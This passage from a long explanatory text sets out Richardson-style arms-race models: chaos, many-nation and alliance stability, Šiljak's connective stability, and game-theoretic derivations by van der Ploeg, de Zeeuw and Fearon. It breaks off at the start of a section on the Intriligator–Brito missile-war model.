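These models do not have to include war, but several modelers treated the onset of chaos as the outbreak of war. Saperstein (1994), in *Chaos As A Tool For Exploring Questions of International Security*, used chaos to represent crisis instability and the possible outbreak of war. In another 1994 paper, *Mathematical modeling of the effects of "capability" and "intent"*, he combined what nations can do with how friendly or hostile they are, and again used the onset of chaos to represent the outbreak of war. Feichtinger and colleagues wanted to control the chaos because, they say, transitions to chaos can be identified with transitions to war.

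Governments that cannot predict what a rival will do may misjudge it, and wars sometimes begin in misjudgement. But the argument also needs an account of what governments do when their forecasts fail. They might attack first, or they might become more cautious, keep larger reserves or open negotiations.

Predictable races can also end in war. The combined budgets of 1909–13 grew almost exactly as Richardson's equations predict for a runaway race, and a world war followed. A runaway race in his linear equations is not chaotic, because anyone who knows the coefficients can calculate its course decades ahead.

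Chaos can also accompany a shift to defensive weapons or disarmament. In 1988, Saperstein and Mayer-Kress modelled the effect of missile defence on the East–West arms race and found a chaotic transition from offensive to defensive weapons if production rates rose sharply. In Scheffran's own 1989 model of the nuclear arms race, chaos-like events occurred on the way to nuclear disarmament.

Grossmann and Mayer-Kress themselves thought it wrong to equate chaos with war or any other global crisis, because arms in a chaotic race can change unpredictably and still stay within limits. In a passage that Scheffran quotes, they wrote that "the really dangerous case is instability", by which they meant arms that grow beyond all limits.

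Evidence of chaos in real races would be hard to collect, because estimating a Lyapunov exponent requires a long series of accurate figures produced by unchanging rules, and Richardson had only five annual totals before the war began. The chaotic models do suggest a limit on forecasting. In the logistic example, errors double each year on average, so a forecast based on an intelligence estimate that is wrong by 1 per cent is worthless after about seven years. An estimate ten times as accurate would extend the forecast by only three or four years.

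## What changes with three or more nations, and with alliances?

Three nations can end up in a runaway race even if any two of them would settle on their own, because each extra rival gives a government more arms to react to. An alliance can calm the race if the allies stop arming against each other, but it can also restart the race by alarming the nation left out.

### The equations for many nations

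With three nations, the first one's equation is

dx₁/dt = −α₁x₁ + k₁₂x₂ + k₁₃x₃ + g₁

Here k₁₂ is the first nation's defence coefficient toward the second, and k₁₃ is its coefficient toward the third. The other two nations have equations of the same form. All the coefficients fit in a square table, or matrix, called A:

| | First nation's arms | Second nation's arms | Third nation's arms |
|---|---|---|---|
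| First nation's reaction | −α₁ | k₁₂ | k₁₃ |
| Second nation's reaction | k₂₁ | −α₂ | k₂₃ |
| Third nation's reaction | k₃₁ | k₃₂ | −α₃ |

The fatigue coefficients run down the diagonal with minus signs, and the defence coefficients fill the other places. If x now stands for the whole list of arms levels and b for the list of grievances, one line covers every nation:

dx/dt = Ax + b

For two nations this is the original pair of equations. A system of n nations has n eigenvalues, and it settles if all of them are negative. (With three or more nations some eigenvalues can be complex, and then their real parts must be negative.)

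### When every nation fears every other

Suppose n nations have the same fatigue coefficient α and the same defence coefficient k toward each of the others. Every unit of arms one nation holds pushes up the arms of n − 1 others, so adding all the equations gives

d(total)/dt = [(n − 1)k − α](total) + all the grievances

As with two matched rivals, the gaps between nations always settle. Only the total can run away, and it settles if

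α > (n − 1)k

Suppose α = 1 and k = 0.6 per year, with a grievance of 10 for each nation. For two nations the larger eigenvalue is 0.6 − 1 = −0.4, and they settle at 25 units each. For three nations the largest eigenvalue is 1.2 − 1 = +0.2, and the race runs away. If two such nations have settled at 25 units and a third joins them with no arms, each of the three holds about 131 units five years later. The race runs away because each government now has two rivals to fear, even though k, its sensitivity to each rival's arms, is unchanged.

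MacKay (2018), in *When Lanchester met Richardson*, quotes Richardson's statement that three unstable pairs always make an unstable triplet, but three stable pairs may also make an unstable one. In the earlier example with α = 0.2 and k = 0.1, two matched budgets each approach £100 million. Adding a third identical country puts them exactly on the border between stability and instability, where each budget grows by £10 million a year forever.

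All this assumes that governments add their fears together, so that a government facing two equal rivals arms twice as fast as it would against one. If each government armed only against its strongest rival, it would behave as if it faced only one, and with these coefficients the race would settle however many nations joined. Britain's rule of matching the next two navies combined lies in between, since a fourth or fifth naval power would not have raised Britain's target unless it overtook one of those two. The number of rivals is therefore of little use to an analyst who doesn't know how governments combine threats.

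### What an alliance does

Now let two of the three nations ally and stop reacting to each other. Write s for the allies' combined arms and z for the outsider's. Each ally still adds 0.6 units a year for every unit the outsider holds, so together they add 1.2:

ds/dt = 1.2z − s + 20

dz/dt = 0.6s − z + 10

This is again a two-sided race, and it settles because the product of the defence coefficients, 0.72, is less than the product of the fatigue coefficients, 1. The largest eigenvalue is √0.72 − 1 = √2 × 0.6 − 1 ≈ −0.15.

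The build-up settles, but at much higher levels of arms than with two nations. The allies settle at about 57 units each and the outsider at about 79, compared with 25 each for a pair with no third nation. A disturbance to the general level of arms takes more than four and a half years to halve.

The calculation assumes that the allies' fear of each other disappears, but the race settles as long as their coefficients toward each other fall from 0.6 to below 0.28. The calculation also assumes that the alliance changes nothing else. If the only other change is that the alliance offends the outsider and doubles its grievance to 20, the race still settles, but at about 79 for each ally and 114 for the outsider.

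A change in the remaining defence coefficients is more serious. The outsider might see the alliance as encirclement and respond more strongly to each ally's arms, and the allies might respond more strongly to the outsider because they have promised to defend each other. If all of these coefficients rise from 0.6 to 0.75, the largest eigenvalue becomes √2 × 0.75 − 1, or about +0.06, and the race runs away again. The threshold is about 0.71, so a rise of about 18 per cent is enough to stop the race from settling. Above about 0.85, the race eventually grows faster than it would have with no alliance.

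Stability also depends on how nations divide into blocs. For blocs of p and q equal nations that fear only the opposing bloc, the largest eigenvalue, which sets the growth rate, is k√(pq) − α. With the same coefficients, k = 0.6 and α = 1, four nations that all fear one another have a growth rate of 0.8. Two blocs of two reduce it to 0.2, and three allies against one reduce it to 0.04. An even division, like that of France and Russia against Germany and Austria-Hungary, is the least stable two-bloc arrangement in these equations because it leaves the most pairs of hostile nations. Many diplomats would still favour an even balance, because neither bloc could then expect to win a war.

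### A test for unequal nations

Nations differ in size, wealth and fear, so we need a test that doesn't assume equal coefficients. If no defence coefficient is negative, the race settles exactly when every eigenvalue of A has a negative real part. The eigenvalue with the largest real part is then always real, so although the arms levels of three or more nations can rise and fall repeatedly, these swings alone can't turn a settling race into a runaway one.

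Finding eigenvalues for ten nations requires a computer, but a reader can do a simpler check by hand. If the fatigue coefficient in every row of the matrix is larger than the sum of the defence coefficients in that row, the race settles. This is because the other nations are no further from their equilibrium levels than the nation that is furthest from its own, so that nation's combined reaction to them cannot outweigh its fatigue, and the largest disturbance shrinks. If the sum of the defence coefficients is larger in every row, the race runs away.

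If some nations pass the test and others fail it, the test doesn't show whether the race is stable. In the alliance example with coefficients of 0.6, each ally passes because its fatigue of 1 exceeds its reaction of 0.6. The outsider fails because its total reaction is 1.2, which exceeds its fatigue of 1, yet the race is stable.

In such cases, the race settles if and only if there is a set of positive arms levels at which every nation would cut its arms, leaving grievances out. In the alliance example, 3 units for each ally and 4 for the outsider is such a set. Each ally's fatigue of 3 exceeds its reaction of 2.4, and the outsider's fatigue of 4 exceeds its reaction of 3.6, so all three would cut. With three mutually hostile nations, no such set exists. The least-armed nation always faces two rivals with at least as many arms as it has, so its reaction is at least 1.2 times its own arms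 level, which is more than its fatigue.

### Stability when links weaken

Šiljak studied alliances in general with an equivalent version of this longer check, which works down the columns of the matrix instead of along its rows. He borrowed the mathematics from economics, where the same kind of matrix describes markets for substitute goods, in which a higher price for one good raises demand for the others.

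His central idea is connective stability. A race is connectively stable if it settles whenever each defence coefficient is multiplied by a number from 0 to 1. The number can differ from link to link, and 0 removes a link entirely. Šiljak proved that a race is connectively stable exactly when it settles with every link at full strength. This is because, at arms levels where every nation would cut, weaker reactions only make each nation cut faster.

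Richardson wrote that when nations form an alliance, the defence coefficients between them "sink to zero". If so, an alliance can't destabilise a race that would otherwise settle. The same holds if two allies become only somewhat less afraid of each other, or if one country becomes neutral and leaves the race. Equilibrium levels can't rise either, provided no grievance is negative. For example, three nations with α = 1, k = 0.3 and grievances of 10 settle at 25 each. If two of them ally, the allies fall to about 16 each and the outsider to about 20, even though the outsider's own coefficients haven't changed.

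The theorem covers only links that weaken. Šiljak concedes that outsiders might react more strongly to the new allies, and suggests using the margin in his inequalities to judge how much stronger the reaction can get before the system becomes unstable. In the example above, the coefficients between the allies and the outsider would have to more than double, from 0.3 to about 0.71, before the race ran away. But if a race is only just stable when the alliance forms, a small increase could be enough.

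The theorem also implies that one unstable pair is enough to make a triplet unstable, which goes beyond Richardson's remark about triplets. A stable triplet would remain stable if both nations in any pair stopped reacting to the third, so that pair must be stable too. As long as no defence coefficient is negative, adding more nations can't stabilise two that are already in a runaway race.

Šiljak obtained a weaker result for his nonlinear model, in which nations care only about relative arms. Alliances leave that race stable too, but he had to assume that a suitable equilibrium exists for every pattern of alliances and that no group of nations ignores everyone outside it. The second assumption rules out a country that reacts to nobody, so his broad conclusion that neutral countries can't destabilise a race is proved only for the linear model.

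### Richardson's ten nations

Richardson applied the many-nation equations to the world of 1935. Ward (2020) prints the resulting ten-nation matrix in *Back to the Future* and describes how Richardson estimated its coefficients in September 1938. Richardson relied on what he had learned about the friendships and hostilities between nations, mainly from British radio and the *Glasgow Herald*. He called this an act "not only of science but also of art", and perhaps of caricature.

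The table applies the simple row check to his numbers, which he multiplied by 30 to make them easier to read.

| Nation | Fatigue | Sum of reactions to the other nine |
|---|---|---|
| Czechoslovakia | 30 | 3 |
| China | 30 | 30 |
| France | 54 | 8 |
| Germany | 30 | 165 |
| Great Britain and Northern Ireland | 45 | 12 |
| Italy | 15 | 72 |
| Japan | 30 | 84 |
| Poland | 30 | 21 |
| United States | 21 | 20 |
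| Soviet Union | 30 | 23 |

Germany, Italy and Japan fail the test by a wide margin, China is at the threshold, and the other six pass. We can't tell from this mixed result whether the race settles, but Ward also gives the determinant of the matrix, which is the product of its eigenvalues. If all ten nations' arms settled, the determinant would be positive, because ten negative eigenvalues have a positive product, and any complex eigenvalues come in pairs whose product is also positive. The determinant is −0.37, so at least one eigenvalue is positive and the race runs away.

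Looking only at pairs would have given a different impression. Germany's coefficient toward Czechoslovakia is 36, and Czechoslovakia's toward Germany is only 2. Their product is 72, far below 900, the product of the two fatigue coefficients, so the two nations' build-ups would have settled if no other nations were involved.

Ward ran the equations on a computer, starting from military budgets that Richardson had taken from *The Literary Digest*. As far as Ward knew, nobody had done this before. He plots four countries (France, Britain, Germany and the Soviet Union), and their spending grows explosively in his simulation. He points out that their real spending also grew exponentially and that a world war had begun by September 1939.

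This does not count as a successful forecast, because Richardson chose his coefficients for 1935 in late 1938, when three more years of rearmament were public knowledge. His estimates may reflect what he had seen. Ward thinks Richardson underestimated how much high military spending restrains further increases in peacetime. He adds that the system probably exaggerates the growth because each nation in it reacts to so many possible rivals, and even to allies.

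According to MacKay, Richardson also wrote that "the world will for most of the time be content with just enough stability". In the equations, that means the largest eigenvalue is slightly below zero, so one new rival or a modest rise in fear could start a runaway race. Richardson's own matrix for 1935 is already unstable. His claim may fairly describe long stretches of history, but nothing in equations with constant coefficients keeps a system close to the point where it becomes unstable. To explain that, he would need some further process, such as governments forming alliances or voters growing tired whenever a race starts to run away.

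Most later researchers went back to pairs of countries or blocs. *Trade, Defence and the Richardson Theory of Arms Races* (Smoker, 1965) is an early exception that covers seven nations. Ward wants researchers to return to the many-nation model and to replace Richardson's newspaper reading with large databases of news events. He counts hostile acts, such as coercion, assaults and fighting, among thirteen countries in 2017, and treats the counts as a first sketch of the links between them.

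These counts are a doubtful substitute for defence coefficients. They produce a strong link from Israel to Germany, although Israel was hardly arming against Germany. A hostile act also isn't the same as a reaction to another nation's arsenal. Ward leaves the fatigue coefficients and the scale of the matrix for later work, and suggests estimating the whole system from military spending. That would take a lot of data, since thirteen nations have 169 coefficients and 13 grievances. Without further assumptions, each nation's equation would need at least fourteen years of changes in spending, and no alliance or friendship could alter a coefficient in that time.

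### Peacekeepers and free riders

In the models so far, no defence coefficient could be negative. Beckmann and colleagues drop this restriction in a three-party model, which can then include a peacekeeper whose presence reduces the others' arms, and allies who spend less when their partners spend more.

In the peacekeeping example, every party returns to its normal level at a rate of 0.05, and every reaction has a strength of 0.1. Without a peacekeeper, the arms of two rivals with these coefficients would run away at a rate of 0.05. The peacekeeper becomes more involved as the rivals arm, and its involvement pushes their arms down. As they cut back, it withdraws so far that they start arming again, and this cycle neither grows nor fades.

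The cycle is endless only because the rivals' growth rate exactly equals the rate at which the peacekeeper returns to its normal level of involvement. If the peacekeeper returned somewhat faster, the swings would fade, and if it returned more slowly, they would grow. A slower return has this effect because involvement left over from an earlier crisis is a late response, and late responses can keep a cycle going. More importantly, a third party can stabilise a pair that would otherwise run away, which is impossible when every nation only provokes the others.

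Free riding can also be stabilising, though alliance leaders complain about partners who leave the spending to others. In the earlier model of two allies and an outsider, fatigue is 1 and the defence coefficients are 0.6. If each ally also cuts 0.6 units a year for every unit its partner holds, the largest eigenvalue falls from −0.15 to −0.4, and the three nations settle at about 18, 18 and 32 instead of 57, 57 and 79.

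If free riding is stronger than fatigue, however, the allies can't settle how to share the burden. In Beckmann and colleagues' alliance example, each ally cuts 0.1 for every unit its partner holds but only 0.05 for every unit of its own, so any small difference between them grows, with one ally arming more while the other arms less. The paper calls this an unstable vortex, but all three eigenvalues are real (0.05, 0.05 and −0.25), so there are no repeated swings. The paper also says that three equal hostile parties settle if fatigue exceeds the reaction coefficient, but fatigue must exceed twice that coefficient. Its supposedly stable example lies exactly on the border between stable and unstable.

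Beckmann and colleagues then built a more general three-party model in which each party can feel differently about each of the others and responds to changes in their hostility. They drew the coefficients at random, most of them from the range −1 to 1, and ran the model 100 times for 100 steps each. In a typical set of runs, only 13 per cent settled, which they took as a reason to doubt the extended model.

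The percentage reflects the random draws more than it reflects international politics. Nobody has shown that real coefficients are spread evenly between −1 and 1, and a narrower range would make reactions weaker and a settled outcome more likely. The simulations do show that three parties with mixed sympathies and hostilities can behave in many ways, including swings that grow or fade.

### Can we add allies' budgets together?

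The political scientist Paul Diehl objects that Richardson added up allies' budgets in his data, which hides the decisions of individual governments and implies that the allies act as a single state and that their enemies see them as one. Diehl also rejects the assumption that allies' defence coefficients toward each other are zero. Some allies are rivals, as Greece and Turkey are within NATO, and some have fought each other.

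Evidence from the years before 1914 supports him. Germany accounted for almost all of its alliance's budget increase in 1913, so the combined figure mostly reflects a German decision. Austria-Hungary had been arming partly against Italy, its own ally. Greece and Turkey are a less certain example because there is little evidence that their military budgets react to each other.

The two practices Diehl criticises rest on different assumptions. Adding allies' arms together is exact in the equations if the allies have equal fatigue, react equally to each other, and alarm the outsider equally per unit of arms. Allies that fear each other can still meet these conditions. If one ally has greater fatigue than the other, the same combined budget will grow at different rates depending on how it is divided between them, so no equation for the total alone can be right.

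Assuming that allies do not fear each other leads to a different mistake. Suppose two allies each have a fatigue coefficient of 1 but add 0.2 units a year for every unit the other holds. Their combined arms behave exactly like those of a single side with a fatigue coefficient of 0.8. An analyst who saw only the total would conclude that the allies were unusually tolerant of the cost of arms and would recommend making weapons more burdensome. The analyst would miss that the allies could also calm the race by reassuring each other.

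## Can the equations be derived from what governments want?

Economists have derived Richardson's equations from the choices of governments that weigh security against cost. But the derivations change what the coefficients mean, and the most fully worked-out one rules out a runaway race. They respond to an old complaint, stated in *Arming and Arms Races* (Fearon 2011), that Richardson's states react automatically and make "no decisions or choices". Richardson would have agreed, since he set out to describe people who did not stop to think.

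### A government that chooses

Suppose a government wants to hold a share θ of its rival's arms, plus a fixed amount s for needs that have nothing to do with the rival. Arms also cost money, so it picks x to make this loss as small as possible:

½(x − θy − s)² + ½cx²

The first term is the harm from missing the target, and the second is the burden of the arms. The constant c sets how heavily that burden weighs against security. Because both terms are squares, a miss twice as large does four times as much harm.

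If the government takes y as given, the loss is smallest where its slope is zero, so that (x − θy − s) + cx = 0. The best level is therefore

x̂ = (θy + s)/(1 + c)

If c is zero, the government holds everything it wants. If c is 1, it settles for half.

If fatigue is read as speed of adjustment, as it was earlier, and the government closes the gap at a speed μ, then dx/dt = μ(x̂ − x), or

dx/dt = [μθ/(1 + c)]y − μx + μs/(1 + c)

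This is Richardson's equation, with k = μθ/(1 + c), α = μ and g = μs/(1 + c). In the earlier stable example, the first side's values of k = 0.3, α = 0.4 and g = 7 fit a government that wants nine-tenths of its rival's arms plus 21 units, has c = 0.2 and closes 40 per cent of the gap each year. Its rival could want half of the first side's arms plus 17.5 units, have c = 0.25 and close half the gap each year. When they settle at 40 and 30 units, the first government would like 48 but thinks the last eight too expensive.

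With subscripts for the two sides, the stability condition αβ > kl becomes

θ₁θ₂ < (1 + c₁)(1 + c₂)

The speeds appear on both sides and cancel. If neither government wants more than parity and arms cost both of them something, the race always settles. A runaway race requires at least one government that wants to be ahead. With the same costs, the earlier runaway example requires the first side to want 1.8 times its rival's arms and the second to want 1.25 times. They can't both reach those ratios, and each side's attempt to do so raises the other's target.

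A government can want to be ahead without being aggressive. If it thinks its weapons are inferior, or that a surprise attack would destroy half of them, it may believe it needs 1.8 times its rival's arsenal just to be safe. So Richardson's warning about mistaking defensiveness for aggression still applies.

We can also use the loss function to check whether the race leaves governments worse off, which Richardson's equations alone don't show. When the two sides hold arms of 40 and 30, their losses are 192 and 141. If both cut their arms by a tenth, both losses fall by about a tenth. But once the second side is down to 27, the first would rather hold about 38 than the agreed 36. The same difficulty arises in the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player does better by arming whatever the other does, though both would prefer that neither armed. Smith names this game as the other influential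 way of modelling arms races.

### When the price of arms changes

In this derivation, the cost of arms affects the defence coefficient and the grievance, while the fatigue coefficient measures only how fast the government adjusts its arms. Suppose arms become more burdensome for the first government in the stable example, so that its c rises from 0.2 to 0.5. Its k then falls from 0.3 to 0.24 and its g from 7 to 5.6, while α stays at 0.4. The two sides now settle at about 29 and 26.

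The government has the same aims as before but faces a higher price. An analyst who estimated the equations before and after the change would wrongly conclude that the government had become less afraid of its rival and less aggrieved. One who used the old coefficients to forecast the effect of the change would still predict 40 and 30.

Economists call this problem the Lucas critique, after Robert Lucas. He argued in 1976 that relations estimated under one policy may not hold under another, because people change their behaviour when the policy changes. The critique especially matters for arms control, which aims to change what governments find worth doing.

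Even the coefficient that changes depends on how governments adjust. Suppose that instead of closing a fixed fraction of the gap each year, the government builds faster the more an extra unit would reduce its loss:

dx/dt = ν(θy + s − (1 + c)x)

Cost now appears only in the fatigue coefficient, ν(1 + c), much as Richardson had imagined. If ν is one-third, the stable example has the same k, α and g as before. When c rises to 0.5, α rises from 0.4 to 0.5 while k and g stay the same. The two sides again settle at about 29 and 26, because the adjustment rule doesn't affect the best levels.

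The derivation is also not evidence for the equations, because it can produce any positive k and α. For any cost c, setting θ = (1 + c)k/α gives those values. To test whether a government was optimising, a researcher would need separate evidence about its aims or costs.

### Guns against consumption

At the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, Intriligator (1964) was already treating reaction lines as lists of best choices in *Some simple models of arms races*. He had each of two contenders choose only the size of its weapons stock, and drew a curve showing its best choice for each stock its opponent might hold. He put Richardson's model in this form, along with a model in which each side aims for a fixed ratio between its stock and the other's.

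The ratio model is the derivation above with s and c both zero. If each side wants 10 per cent more than its rival, the race runs away, and if each is content with 10 per cent less, both eventually disarm. Intriligator also allowed for strategy and the limits on what a country can afford, which neither model includes.

Statistical studies usually dealt with affordability by adding national income to the equations, as Smith notes. The economist Dagobert Brito built it into the choice itself in a 1972 model, which Brito and Intriligator (1974), in *Uncertainty and the Stability of the Armaments Race*, summarise. Each country divides its national product Y between consumption C and new weapons Z, and its stock of weapons M changes according to

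dM/dt = Z − BM

where B is the upkeep that each weapon needs per year. The country values both consumption and defence, and its defence index rises with its own weapons and falls with its rival's. It chooses its spending to get the most satisfaction over all future years, with later years discounted at a rate r.

At an equilibrium, the security from one more weapon must add as much satisfaction as the lost consumption takes away. If yearly upkeep is 10 per cent of the purchase price and the discount rate is 5 per cent, a weapon that costs £100 million must provide security worth £15 million of consumption a year. A country stops buying when the next weapon would provide less.

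The budget also limits how large the stock of arms can get. If annual upkeep costs 10 per cent of the stock's value, a stock worth ten years' output would use up the whole national product. Brito and Intriligator assume that people would never accept having nothing to consume, so the stock always stays below Y/B, the national product divided by the upkeep rate. Neither country's arms can therefore grow without limit unless its economy does.

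Whether the two countries settle depends on how they look ahead. Brito and Intriligator argue that an equilibrium is stable if both countries are myopic, meaning that each plans as though its rival's current stock would never change. But their proof shows only that each country moves toward its own reaction line, which does not guarantee stability. If the lines are S-shaped and cross three times, as in the earlier example, the middle crossing is unstable even though both countries move toward their lines.

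If countries instead plan around future stocks predicted from current stocks and their rates of change, Brito and Intriligator say that stability is in question. A small change to Richardson's equations shows why. Suppose each government in the stable example responds to the arms its rival will hold in T years if the present trend continues, so that the first side reacts to y + T·dy/dt instead of y. If the second side starts to build one unit a year faster, the first replies by building kT units a year faster, and the second then speeds up by a further klT² units a year. If klT² is greater than 1, each round is larger than the last and the equilibrium is unstable. In the stable example, this happens when governments extrapolate more than about four years ahead.

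A government can also look ahead by predicting how its rival will respond to its purchases. In the stable example, the second side eventually adds 0.4 units for every unit the first side holds. If the first government takes this into account, it chooses about 35 units instead of 40, because each unit it gives up also reduces its rival's arms. The second side then settles at 28, and both governments are better off than at 40 and 30. Anticipating a rival's response can therefore lower arms on both sides, whereas extrapolating the rival's trend can make a stable race unstable.

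### Fixed plans and responsive rules

When both governments anticipate each other over many years, the problem becomes a differential game, in which each player continuously influences a shared, changing state to pursue its own goal. In an arms race, the state is the two weapons stocks, and each government influences it through spending. The control theorists Marwan Simaan and Jose Cruz recast Richardson's model this way in *Formulation of Richardson's Model of Arms Race from a Differential Game Viewpoint* (1975).

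The usual solution is a Nash equilibrium, in which each side's strategy is the best reply to the other's. A strategy can take two forms. In open-loop play, each government fixes its spending for every future year at the start. In feedback play, each government adopts a rule that gives its spending for any pair of stocks, and the rule must be the best one to follow from whatever pair the two sides reach. This requirement excludes bluffs, because a government cannot rely on a threat it would not want to carry out when the time came.

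*Nash Equilibrium Strategies for the Problem of Armament Race and Control*, another paper from the same year, has the two sides make decisions in stages. If costs are quadratic and both sides play feedback strategies, the equations have the same structure as Richardson's. The slope of a quadratic cost function is a straight line, so the best spending is a fixed amount plus a multiple of each side's stock. Simaan and Cruz suggested that analysts could therefore predict Richardson's coefficients by solving the game. They also thought the method could help a large nation judge the effects of giving economic or military aid to smaller nations in an arms race. The predictions would be only as good as the cost functions, and if the game has a fixed final stage, the coefficients generally change as that stage approaches.

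### Why rivals who can see each other arm less

Van der Ploeg and de Zeeuw (1987) conclude in *Perfect equilibrium in a model of competitive arms accumulation* that rivals hold fewer weapons if they can monitor each other's stocks. They compare feedback play, which requires such monitoring, with open-loop play, which does not. In their model, the West is a market economy that pays for weapons through taxes, and the East is a planned economy. This economic difference does not matter because they assume that both sides have the same tastes and technology and that taxes do not distort people's choices.

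Each side's security depends only on the difference between the two stocks, and each would like a lead of m units. In a simplified notation, with u for the first side's spending on new weapons, its loss in each year is

½pu² + ½q(x − y − m)²

Here p is the weight on spending and q is the weight on missing the desired lead. Weapons wear out at a rate δ, so dx/dt = u − δx, and governments discount the future at a rate r. Under both kinds of play, spending in equilibrium has the form u = A + ψ(y − x), where A is a constant amount and ψ is the extra spending for each unit by which the side is behind. Substituting this gives

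dx/dt = ψy − (ψ + δ)x + A

which is Richardson's equation with k = ψ, α = ψ + δ and g = A. The two kinds of play give different values of ψ and A:

Open-loop: 2ψ² + (r + 2δ)ψ = q/p and A = qm/[p(r + δ)]

Feedback: 3ψ² + (r + 2δ)ψ = q/p and A = qm/[p(r + δ + ψ)]

In an invented example, weapons wear out at 10 per cent a year, the discount rate is 5 per cent, q/p is 0.105 and each side wants to be 10 units ahead.

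| | Open-loop plans | Feedback rules |
|---|---|---|
| Defence coefficient | 0.175 | 0.15 |
| Fatigue coefficient | 0.275 | 0.25 |
| Grievance | 7 | 3.5 |
| Arms each side settles at | 70 | 35 |

The reason is that a lead shrinks faster when the rival can respond to it. If the rival's plan is fixed, an extra weapon gives a lead that shrinks only as the weapon wears out, at 10 per cent a year. If the rival can see the weapon and respond, it also closes the gap by 15 per cent a year, so the lead shrinks at 25 per cent a year. After discounting, the extra weapon is worth half as much, and each government buys half as many. Neither side gets its lead of 10 units in either case, but each spends 3.5 units a year under feedback play instead of 7.

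The published version, *Perfect Equilibrium in a Model of Competitive Arms Accumulation* (1990), adds that welfare is higher under feedback play. Van der Ploeg and de Zeeuw conclude that countries should be encouraged to watch each other's arsenals, and that a treaty should make this possible.

The conclusion depends on how governments value a lead. If each extra unit of lead is always worth the same, neither side has a reason to spend more when it falls behind, so ψ is zero and monitoring makes no difference. The model also leaves out the possibility of a country using what it learns about its rival's weapons to attack those weapons.

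Both kinds of play are worse for the two countries than cooperation. Because security depends only on the difference between the stocks, equal arsenals of 70 make neither country safer than having no weapons at all. Two cooperating governments would stop buying weapons and let their stocks wear out. But if each side still wants a lead, each has a reason to break the agreement. If neither wants a lead (m = 0), A is zero and the stocks wear out even without an agreement.

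Van der Ploeg and de Zeeuw regard only the feedback version as a proper foundation for Richardson's equations. The open-loop version has the same form, but its "defence coefficient" only describes two plans that were made together. If an accident destroyed ten of the rival's weapons, a government following an open-loop plan would carry on as before, whereas one following Richardson's equations would slow its own build-up.

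The feedback version has a different weakness. It leads to Richardson's rivalry equations, in which build-ups always settle. It therefore explains why two governments might hold 35 units each when both would prefer none, but it cannot explain a race that keeps accelerating.

It also gives fatigue an odd meaning. If the weight on spending, p, doubles in the example, each side's arms fall from 35 to about 21. But the fatigue coefficient also falls, from 0.25 to about 0.20, because governments that find weapons more expensive respond less to any gap. A low fatigue coefficient would therefore suggest that a country is more sensitive to the cost of its arms, not less.

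Larrosa (2016), in *Arms build-up and arms race in optimal economic growth*, later drew a similar contrast in a model of two growing economies. He links one type of equilibrium to internal reasons for producing weapons, which he compares to an arms build-up, and another to external reasons, which he compares to an arms race. He finds that an economy can support a defence sector and still grow, but that a tight race can harm growth.

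### McGinnis's criticism of rigid models

Derivations like these treat a country as a single decision maker with a lasting goal. In the differential games, each government must also know its rival's goals to work out how the rival would respond. Real budgets come out of bargaining between ministries, legislatures and armed services, and the negotiators change with each election or purge.

The political scientist Michael McGinnis argued in *Richardson, Rationality, and Restrictive Models of Arms Races* (1991) that much of the research after Richardson had followed him in paying little attention to domestic politics and decision-making. Researchers had adopted more sophisticated models, measures and statistics, but he thought they made little progress because they still relied on rigid models and read their statistical tests too literally. He particularly objected to how they used the tests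 to decide whether external or internal causes of arming were stronger.

The quadratic derivation shows how such tests can mislead. In it, k is μθ/(1 + c), so it depends on the cost of arms, c, and the speed of government, μ, as well as on concern about the rival, θ. A researcher who estimates that k is close to zero therefore can't conclude that the rival doesn't matter. The first government in the stable example wants to match nine-tenths of its rival's arms and has a k of 0.3. If its ministries worked at a quarter of the speed, k would be 0.075, although the rival would matter to it just as much. It would have the same k if it kept its original speed but wanted to match just under a quarter of its rival's arms.

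McGinnis still defended rational choice, arguing that simple rational models, much less restrictive than Richardson's, could account implicitly for the complexities of arms rivalries. A loss function can do this to some extent, since c could rise when a finance ministry gains influence and θ could rise when generals do. But the analyst then has to explain why c and θ change, and one who is free to adjust them every year can fit almost any budget. Smith observes that Richardson's equations have prompted much more statistical work than game theory has, and that game theory papers tend to illustrate the mathematics with historical examples rather than test the theory.

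### The decision to attack

Governments in all the models above choose how much to arm, but never whether to attack. Fearon argues that a model of an arms race must at least let states choose whether to build in successive periods, let arms accumulate, and let either state attack in any period. As of 2011, he knew of no model that did all three. Richardson's model gave states no choices, and in models based on a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, arms did not accumulate and states could not attack. Robert Powell's 1993 model let states arm and attack repeatedly, but their arms did not carry over between periods. Others, including a 1985 model by Brito and Intriligator, allowed only one round of arming.

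Fearon's criticism of the Prisoner's Dilemma models also applies to the differential games, which assume that both players will still exist next year. If a state keeps an agreement while its rival secretly builds up arms, the rival may conquer it before it can retaliate.

In the simplest version of his own model, two identical states decide in each period whether to build one unit of arms. Each then sees what the other has built and decides whether to attack. An attack succeeds if the attacker has at least R times as many arms as the defender, where R is greater than 1, and the winner permanently takes some of the loser's resources. If conquest is worth enough and the states are patient enough, both build until neither could win by building one more unit while the other built none. When both hold a units, that means a + 1 is less than Ra, so they stop at the smallest whole number above 1/(R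 − 1).

| Advantage an attacker needs | Units each state builds before stopping |
|---|---|
| 3 to 1 | 1 |
| 2 to 1 | 2 |
| 1.5 to 1 | 3 |
| 1.1 to 1 | 11 |

In Fearon's model, a level of arms is stable if neither state would gain by building more and attacking. This differs from stability in Richardson's sense. The possibility of attack also makes complete disarmament harder. Two states that agree to stop buying weapons risk only losing a lead in van der Ploeg and de Zeeuw's model, but in Fearon's, either of two unarmed states could conquer the other by building a single unit of arms, so no agreement to stay below the stable level can hold by itself. Agreements might still help states reduce their arms together from a higher level, if arms are costly to maintain. In another version of Fearon's model, where the chance of victory varies smoothly with the balance of arms, two states may fight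 at the outset because they expect building up to a stable level to cost more than it is worth.

Fearon's results support van der Ploeg and de Zeeuw's advice about monitoring, but for a different reason. If each state can better detect a build-up by the other, neither can gain as large a lead before the other responds, so both can safely stop at a lower level of arms.

His model also allows a race that never ends, which theirs does not. As R approaches 1, even a slight lead is enough for conquest, and the level at which both states can stop rises without limit. At R = 1, both build in every period forever and neither ever attacks. But their arms grow by one unit per period, so the race doesn't accelerate as Richardson's does.

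## What does the missile-war model of Intriligator and Brito add?

The missile-war model of Michael Intriligator and Dagobert Brito shows which combinations of two rivals' missile stocks would let each side deter the other, and which would let a side strike first and suffer only losses it could accept. It also gives Richardson's equations a military meaning. If each government builds just enough missiles to deter its rival, the result is a Richardson race, which settles only if mutual deterrence is possible.

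The states in Fearon's model also choose whether to attack, but he takes as given how much stronger an attacker needs to be. In the missile-war model, that margin depends on how accurate the missiles are, how fast each side can fire them and how long the victim takes to reply.

### The four equations

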